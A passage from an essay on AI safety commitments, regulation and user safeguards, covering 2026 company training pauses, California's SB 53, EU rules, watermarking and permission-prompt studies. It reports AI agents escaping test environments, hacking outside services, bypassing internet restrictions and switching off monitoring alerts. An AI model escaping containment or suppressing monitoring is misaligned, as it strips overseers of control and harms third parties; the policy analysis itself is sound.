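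Karnofsky doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes the industry, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma also gains when its rival holds back. His point holds if such a company would rather race than have everyone slow down, as a company hoping to catch up might. A promise that others would slow down too wouldn't persuade that company to do so, and only a law or some other outside pressure could.

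*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The team with the highest skill after subtracting its safety precautions wins, and the fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely a disaster is. More teams and more hostility between them can raise the danger. So can more information about one another's skill, because teams that know they are nearly level take fewer precautions, while a team that is far ahead can be careful without losing. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead fits this model. The result about information raises a concern about policies that rely on published reports, but it applies to information about rivals' abilities. In the assurance game, evidence about rivals' safeguards makes keeping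 one's own more attractive.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han et al., 2022) modelled developers who could choose whether to sign an agreement to act safely. Those who signed and then broke the agreement faced a penalty from their peers or an institution. Safe behaviour spread when it benefited society, without the harm to innovation that came from punishing all risk-taking. This result depends on the penalty, and although Anthropic's pledge was also voluntary, nobody could fine the company for withdrawing it. The only damage was to its reputation.

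### Pauses in 2026

The prisoner's dilemma does not fully explain how leading companies behave, because OpenAI paused alone twice within two months. In July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the company halted reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

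In August, by contrast, Anthropic said it need not pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its new duty to publish risk assessments thus gave it a public argument for continuing.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. After an agent in a training run bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company moved this work into an offline environment and had its strongest models look for ways out. Its new safety monitoring has a 20% compute overhead, according to The Next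 Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. That is far above the 3% of computing power that Shlegeris imagined a careless company would spare, though the two percentages may not be shares of the same total.

These pauses show that competition doesn't make stopping impossible, but they are consistent with Karnofsky's forecast that no leading company would pause unilaterally by a significant amount because of a policy like Anthropic's. OpenAI stopped for eleven days and for two weeks, in both cases after a visible failure. It may have had good commercial reasons to stop, because a short pause hurts a company far less than the payoffs in the table suggest, and another escape could have brought lawsuits or new laws.

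Anthropic followed in November, nine months after dropping its pledge. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and may extend the delay in January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, but the company was under pressure. It had just listed on the stock market, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so there was no sign that investors saw the delay as a serious loss, though one morning's trading is little evidence. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic had also held back some releases until it improved its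 filters against misuse.

Anthropic still does less on its own than it asks of the industry. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, while Anthropic will try waiting 14 days.

Forecasters predicting whether a company will pause should therefore give more weight to recent incidents and public pressure than to the wording of its pledge, and should expect the pause to last weeks. The three pauses in training that these companies announced in 2026 ran from eleven days to at least six weeks, and each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume. All were far shorter than the years that Karnofsky thought it might take to protect against state-backed attackers. Amodei calls a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to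 believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic has attached no threshold or test to that promise, so an outsider could never show that the company had broken it.

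## Laws that make AI companies follow their own safety plans

A company that weakened its voluntary safety pledge risked only its reputation. But since January 2026, a large AI developer can face a fine in California for breaking its own safety plan. The state's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets each company largely choose what its safety framework says but requires the company to follow it.

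### What SB 53 requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies have four main duties:

1. Publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights.
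2. Publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments carried out under the framework.
3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months.
4. Report any "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

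The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects employees who work on these risks and report a breach.

The fine for breaking these rules is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Even for the smallest company covered in full, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the fine does not apply to them, so for them these duties work more like a voluntary commitment.

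SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore rewrite its framework as openly as Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026 without breaking the law.

New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach: companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they say. So far, a small nonprofit has done much of the public checking.

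### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a self-described industry watchdog, made its first allegation in February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. It concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous abilities. The framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

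OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company conceded its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Based on indirect tests and staff judgement, OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this.

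Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release, and that the company could not rule out autonomy because an earlier, weaker model already led the world on autonomous tasks. OpenAI may have described its original intention correctly, but it interpreted its own rule in its favour when the rule would have burdened it.

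The second allegation is less open to interpretation. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and to assign it a tier from one to three for each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the published safety reports for the next three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

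OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. This defence is reasonable for cyber risk, since OpenAI had publicly given Astra its highest rating, "critical". It is much weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not cover. OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers internally, but SB 53 requires companies to publish summaries of the assessments they make under their frameworks.

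The law does not define what counts as a single violation. Three releases without tiers could count as three violations, or as twelve if the four categories in each release are counted separately. The maximum fine would be small either way, at $3 million or $12 million.

The Midas Project could make these allegations only because OpenAI had published both a specific promise and the documents that should have shown it keeping that promise. The allegations are poor evidence about how OpenAI compares with other developers, because a violation by a company with a less specific framework would have been harder to detect.

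### Why the July attack fell outside the reporting duty

California said that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The table compares the attack with each of the four kinds of critical safety incident that the law recognises.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The July attack |
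|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured | No reported deaths or injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Far below the law's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | OpenAI lost control, but there were no reported injuries |
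| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially raises catastrophic risk | The models got around OpenAI's controls, but an escape does not by itself prove deception or a materially higher catastrophic risk |

Oddly, if a thief copied all of a leading model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under the first row's heading unless someone died or was hurt.

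OpenAI announced the July attack voluntarily. It later told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A company could have dozens of such escapes, report none of them and still comply with the reporting duty, as long as nobody was hurt. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. A low total would be weak evidence that developers rarely lose control of their models.

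One later episode comes closer to the law's fourth category. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This was ordinary internal use, so the exception for tests would not apply. OpenAI had to report the episode only if the agents used deception and materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and the company makes the first judgement on both.

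The reporting duty did not cover the July attack, but other parts of the law may have, because OpenAI still had to follow its framework while testing the models.

Politicians and the company soon asked for stronger rules. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing his stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order covers audits and a "kill switch" for the most advanced systems, according to CalMatters' *California Takes Action on AI Safety with Kill Switch* (2026).

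OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation and to strengthen their security. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI had already begun paying for such safeguards, which it said caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A rule for everyone would impose similar costs on its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thought the rule might protect large developers from smaller competitors and also be necessary for safety. Both are plausible. Whatever OpenAI's motive, forecasters can expect a company that already bears a cost to support a law that imposes it on competitors.

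### The Attorney General's suit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. He alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

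*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) identifies the suit's two claims as public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and the complaint's first page cites those two statutes. Neither claim is under SB 53. SB 53 could still matter because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so breaking another law can also violate it. In the complaint's introduction, the attorney general alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 prohibits.

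Bonta probably chose the older laws partly for their remedies. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its framework faces only a fine, but Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The older laws also avoid the question of whether the attack was a critical safety incident.

Four advocacy groups made a similar choice that month when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The groups argue in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that a court should intervene because the companies cannot reliably control their systems. Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's fines.

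The suit also shows how little information a company may give an investigator. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta says in his complaint that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, and no court has yet tested either account.

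The suit is weak evidence that SB 53 changes behaviour. OpenAI paused training and began building stronger containment before Bonta sued, and the escapes had already given it strong reasons to do so. The law may have added some pressure if OpenAI expected an investigation, but nobody can separate that effect from the effect of the embarrassment over the attack.

### Europe's code for general-purpose AI

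The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that sets out one way to meet these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models and calls for their developers to write a safety framework and a detailed report on each model.

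The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way. A forecaster should therefore not assume that a company will comply because it signed, or that it won't because it refused.

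Mistral's failure to publish the safety framework it promised at Seoul does not necessarily breach the code, which it signed. The code requires companies to send their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but does not always require them to publish them. The regulator can read more in Europe than in California, but outsiders may see less. Outsiders in California can read the plans but cannot sue for the fines.

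The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and require changes. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

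The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, about three weeks after it gained these powers. A request does not mean that the office thinks a company broke the rules. But the Commission can fine a company that ignores one or gives a misleading answer, so requests should produce better evidence than a list of signatories. New York City's regulator, by contrast, mostly waited for complaints about hiring software.

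### Whether the duty encourages vaguer plans

A company that can be punished for breaking its own plan has a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer has a 95% chance of keeping each promise in its framework, independently of the others. With 20 promises that outsiders can check, the chance that it breaks at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With five, the chance is about 23%. The fines may be trivial, but each breach can also bring bad publicity and a lawsuit. A company can reduce that risk by taking more care or, more cheaply, by deleting promises.

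California's legislators removed two protections against this. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, an earlier draft required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, required an outside auditor to check each year whether a company had followed its plan. The final law requires a company to describe only how it "approaches" each matter, and it doesn't require the audit. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

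Companies have recently weakened their pledges to pause, which fits the worry. But Anthropic blamed competition for its change, and it had been relaxing some of its duties since 2024, so the timing alone cannot show that the law contributed.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, by contrast, was more specific than the Preparedness Framework in at least one respect, adding loss of control as a category with its own tiers. OpenAI probably added it because the European code names the same four kinds of risk and asks companies to define tiers for them. A regulator can limit vagueness by specifying what a plan must contain.

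However, OpenAI then assessed its models and made its decisions under the other document, which it had written for itself. The specific plan was for regulators. This resembles paper compliance with the surgical checklist. A company with two frameworks can make the legal one as detailed as regulators like without changing much of its work.

The best test would be to count the checkable promises in each company's framework before and after January 2026, then check how many the company kept. METR's December 2025 comparison could serve as part of the baseline. Until someone does this, a forecaster should expect nearly every large developer to publish the required framework, but be much less confident that developers will follow their frameworks when these conflict with their release plans.

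### Governments that missed their own deadlines

Governments comply late too. The AI Act required each EU member state to name its enforcement authorities by 2 August 2025. Many missed the deadline, including Germany, the EU's largest economy. The European Commission can take a government to court for this, but that takes years. Companies in those countries had to wait to learn who would supervise them.

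The EU then postponed some of the Act's main duties, which include risk management, documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved their start to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas, such as software that ranks job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. That was six days before the duties for hiring software would have begun.

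The delay was reasonable because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were also late. But it rewarded companies that had waited. An employer that paid to meet the August 2026 date did so about 16 months earlier than it had to, and next time it may wait until the deadline looks certain. A forecast for a new AI law should therefore include the chance that the government postpones it and the chance that no regulator is ready, as well as the compliance rate once it is in force.

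### Marking AI-generated images

The AI Act requires companies whose systems generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. An image generator can do this by adding a label to the file's metadata or an invisible pattern to the picture. People who publish deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) must also disclose that they are artificial. These duties began to apply in August 2026, but generators already on the market got some extra time.

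Marking is among the cheapest measures in the Act. It does not make the images worse, and companies can use a shared standard or free software. But low cost was not enough to get most image generators to mark their images adequately before the law required it. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) checked 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 19 (38%) and adequate labelling of deepfakes in nine (18%).

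The White House study found that six of eight companies used watermarking, a much higher rate than in the audit of 50 generators. The methods differ, but the most likely explanation is that the White House group consisted of prominent companies that had promised to watermark. The 50 generators included many smaller services with less reputation to protect. A forecaster who started from the prominent companies' rate would have expected about twice as much marking as the audit found.

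The audit gives a baseline from before the duty applied, and its detection tool is public, so other researchers can repeat the check on the same systems. They would need to separate new systems from older ones that still had extra time to comply. A rough forecast is that between half and three-quarters of widely used generators will mark their output adequately a year after the duty applies to them. The larger services face real fines and can switch marking on for everyone at once, while small services outside Europe may not know about the rule or may doubt that anyone will enforce it against them.

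The EU also has a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which at least 180 organisations have signed. That number shows that many organisations want a recognised way to meet the duty, but it doesn't give a rate of uptake, because nobody has a list of all the organisations the duty covers. 180 signatures would be 60% of 300 organisations but under 4% of 5,000. Organisations also sign before they do the work, so in the five-step account of compliance a signature is evidence of awareness and of an intention to adopt, while the 2025 audit measured what the generators produced.

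Even an accurate count of compliant companies would not show how many images carry a mark, because one popular generator without marking can produce more images than a hundred small services that have it. Anyone can download an open-weight image model and remove its marking step, and a screenshot usually strips the hidden label from a file. People who want to deceive have the most reason to do either, so marking will work best on images that were not meant to deceive. To forecast how well marking protects the public, researchers would have to sample the images people see online and measure how many of the AI-generated ones still carry a readable mark.

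## AI users: workplace rules, permission prompts and parental controls

Some safeguards work only if the people who use AI cooperate, and opinion polls suggest that they would. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

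Such answers are a poor guide to what people do when following a safeguard is up to them. The poll covered what the country should do, not what respondents intended to do themselves, and giving an opinion required nothing further of them. Someone can want slower AI development and still skip a tedious check at work without contradicting themselves, since one person's check has no effect on the pace of development.

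People can fail to use a safeguard in three ways. Some refuse it, as when a programmer switches off an AI tool's requests for approval. Some ignore it, as when they approve those requests without reading them. Others don't know it exists. A count of unprotected users combines all three groups, but they need different remedies. Telling people about a safeguard can help those who have never heard of it, but it will do little for someone who has already decided against it.

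### Company rules on AI at work

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) asked employees how often they had used AI in various questionable ways. The full study surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries from November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The workplace findings come from more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School.

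The question began "At your work, how often have you…", and the answers ranged from "never" to "very often". The report's headline figures count everyone who did not answer "never", including people who answered "rarely". The table shows both these figures and the share who answered "sometimes" or more often.

| Behaviour, among employees who use AI | At least rarely | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|
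| Used AI in ways that break policies or guidelines | 44% | 31% |
| Put company information into a public AI tool | 48% | 34% |
| Used AI without knowing whether it was allowed | 56% | 38% |
| Presented AI-generated content as their own | 55% | 39% |
| Avoided revealing that they had used AI | 61% | 42% |

These percentages describe employees who use AI. Because 27% of all employees said they never use it intentionally at work, the 44% who had broken a rule make up roughly a third of all employees.

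Employees were most likely to put company information into public tools, or do similar things, where they said their employer had banned generative AI (67%). They were less likely to do so where a policy guided its use (56%), and least likely where there was no policy (33%). The University of Melbourne and KPMG suggest that outright bans may be ineffective.

The 67% is weaker evidence against bans than it looks because it covers only AI users. It leaves out employees who obeyed a ban by not using AI, so it mostly describes people who had already disregarded the ban. Only 6% of respondents reported a ban, and employers may be more likely to impose one after catching staff misusing AI. Some employees do seem to obey, since 14% of those who never use AI said one reason was that their employer did not approve or allow it. A fair test would compare all the staff of similar firms with and without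 a ban.

About 41% of employees said their organisation had no policy or guidance on generative AI, and 19% did not know whether it had any. In the five-step account of compliance, these workers do not get past the first or second step. An employer could easily tell the 19% what the rule is, but that would not help with employees who know the rule and hide their use of AI.

The survey was anonymous, but employees may still have under-reported misconduct to look better. Vague wording could also have led to over-reporting. The report's text describes the uploaded material as sensitive, but its chart label says only "company information", which could include a published brochure. The answers also predate the spread of AI agents, which can act on a company's systems as well as receive its data.

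### How often users approve what an agent does

AI agents can run commands, edit files and send messages. Many ask the user to approve some of these actions first, through what developers call a permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before running any command or changing any file. Users who found this tiresome could confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, or turn off all the prompts.

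Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and an earlier post put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because nearly all the requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they don't approve everything automatically. But a plan is easier to judge than a line of code, and a user may reject one just because they prefer a different approach.

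To find out whether people were reading permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked the same command in 89% of cases, including 800 in which the tester had approved it. Testers refused six commands that the check had allowed.

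People working on their own projects probably reject more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a mistake could not destroy anything they cared about. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and may have assumed that the tasks were safe. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. But even users who rejected twice the share that the testers did would still approve nearly three-quarters of the dangerous commands.

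The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell within a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Social distancing during the pandemic declined by a smaller proportion over months. Some of the drop among testers could come from differences between them, if careless people get through prompts faster and so reach the fiftieth sooner.

Users describe their own behavior more favorably. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Eight other people left the survey early because they had not noticed agents asking for permission.

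Approving a permission prompt without reading it is a form of paper compliance, since the log shows that a human authorised the action. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%, not significantly lower than the 67% among the others. Code review can miss a command that deletes a database or copies a password, because such commands may leave no trace in the code.

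Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. The sample was small and came from LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general. Still, the results suggest that publicising incidents would not be enough to make people read permission prompts.

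### Experience and switching prompts off

As users gain experience, many stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

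Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the reasons Anthropic lists for interruptions give it only modest support. In 32% of cases users were supplying missing context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, so many interruptions were about getting the work done. Interrupting also comes too late if the agent has already deleted something.

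By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which are text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These users had opted out of the safeguard, whereas the testers who approved a dangerous command had mostly ignored it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31 the permission prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the action. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it approves everything in the script. Because the study covered only cases that went wrong, it can't show how often either situation leads to damage.

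### Lessons from browser warnings

Web browsers had a similar problem with security warnings. In laboratory studies, most people clicked through them, and many security experts concluded that ordinary users ignore warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) checked this against more than 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users at home and at work.

People were more careful than the laboratory results suggested. They continued past 9% to 23% of browser warnings about malicious software and phishing (sites that impersonate others to steal passwords). They also continued past 33% of Firefox's warnings that a site's encrypted connection might not be genuine, and 70.2% of Chrome's.

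The number of clicks needed to get past a warning only partly explains why Chrome users continued more often than Firefox users. Connection warnings took one click to dismiss in Chrome and three in Firefox. But malware and phishing warnings took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, and Chrome users still continued more often. Firefox also saved an exception once a user had made it, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings about the same site. Akhawe and Felt found signs that people pay less attention to warnings they see often, and that technically skilled people ignore warnings more.

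False alarms probably matter too. Almost every warning about malicious software was correct, but many connection warnings came from harmless mistakes by the site's owner. Permission prompts are more like the connection warnings, since nearly every request is harmless, and they appear far more often than either kind of warning. Their users are also disproportionately programmers. Even without Anthropic's experiment, these facts suggest a high rate of careless approval.

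The browser study also gives reason for caution about that experiment. Akhawe and Felt cite a laboratory study in which more than 40% of participants said the lab setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task.

### Fewer prompts in plainer language

People do better when permission prompts are few and easy to understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 Americans who did not work in software to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Each prompt explained the action in ordinary words.

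People who had to decide on every action blocked 60% of the excessive actions. In a second group, a model approved the routine actions and referred the rest, including all seven excessive ones, to the user. This group blocked 54%. A third group first wrote their own standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked 40%.

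The standing rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask" and then usually approved the action when prompted. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. They may have felt that setting the rules had already protected them. Yan added extra participants to this group after the random assignment, and the exercise involved no real money or messages, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

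The 60% and Anthropic's 13.6% measure different things, because a lounge pass is not a dangerous command and some participants may have wanted it. But the difference is large enough to guide a first estimate. A forecaster could assume that a typical user will stop about 15% of dangerous actions when a technical prompt appears dozens of times a day, and about half when the prompt is rare and in plain language.

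### Automated checks instead of constant prompts

Anthropic responded by no longer relying on the user's attention. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans began in "auto mode" unless the user had chosen otherwise. In this mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool resumes asking the user for permission. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

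Cursor, another coding tool, introduced a similar feature called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak, who announced it, also argue that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing enough of them.

Under the new default, a forecast depends less on how carefully users review each of hundreds of prompts and more on how accurate the automated check is. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, the check missed 17%. Anthropic admitted then that the change could make things worse for someone who carefully reviewed every action, and it still advises people to personally review risky changes to live systems.

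Evidence from real use favours the automated check, but less decisively. In sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An attacker who finds a command that the automated check wrongly allows may also be able to use it against everyone who relies on that check, a risk that doesn't arise when many careless users each decide for themselves.

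### Parental controls

Parental supervision tools require a parent to set them up and a teenager to accept them. Uptake on social media has been very low. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate hearing in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. The *Washington Post* reported that month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022, and that only a single-digit percentage of the parents using it had changed any settings.

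The uptake rates don't distinguish parents who had never heard of the tools from those who had decided against them or whose teenagers had said no. In the Instagram report, the parents who adopted the tool mostly left it alone. That may be reasonable if they were happy with the settings, but multiplying the two rates implies that fewer than 1% of teenagers on Instagram had a parent who had adjusted anything.

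Instagram later automatically moved teenagers into accounts with stricter settings, which those under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen. Meta, which owns Instagram, said in April 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions. The figure is Meta's own and counts only teenagers whose accounts show their real age, but the difference from the old tool is very large.

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off features such as voice and image generation. The parent may also get an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it, but OpenAI then tells the parent.

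Without a count from OpenAI, a reasonable starting estimate is that 2% to 10% of teenage users will have a linked parent. News coverage of the lawsuit probably made parents more aware of the tool than they ever were of Snapchat's, but many may not know that their child uses ChatGPT. The teenagers who most want to keep their conversations private are the most likely to refuse the link, so the tool may miss many of those it was meant to help. In January 2026 OpenAI began using a system that doesn't depend on a parent. It estimates from an account's activity whether the user is under 18 and applies stricter settings if so.

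### Age checks in Britain and Australia

On 25 July 2025 Britain made age checks compulsory for sites that carry pornography and some other content harmful to children. Users typically prove their age with a face scan, a bank card or an identity document. In polls taken soon afterwards, about seven in ten Britons supported the rules.

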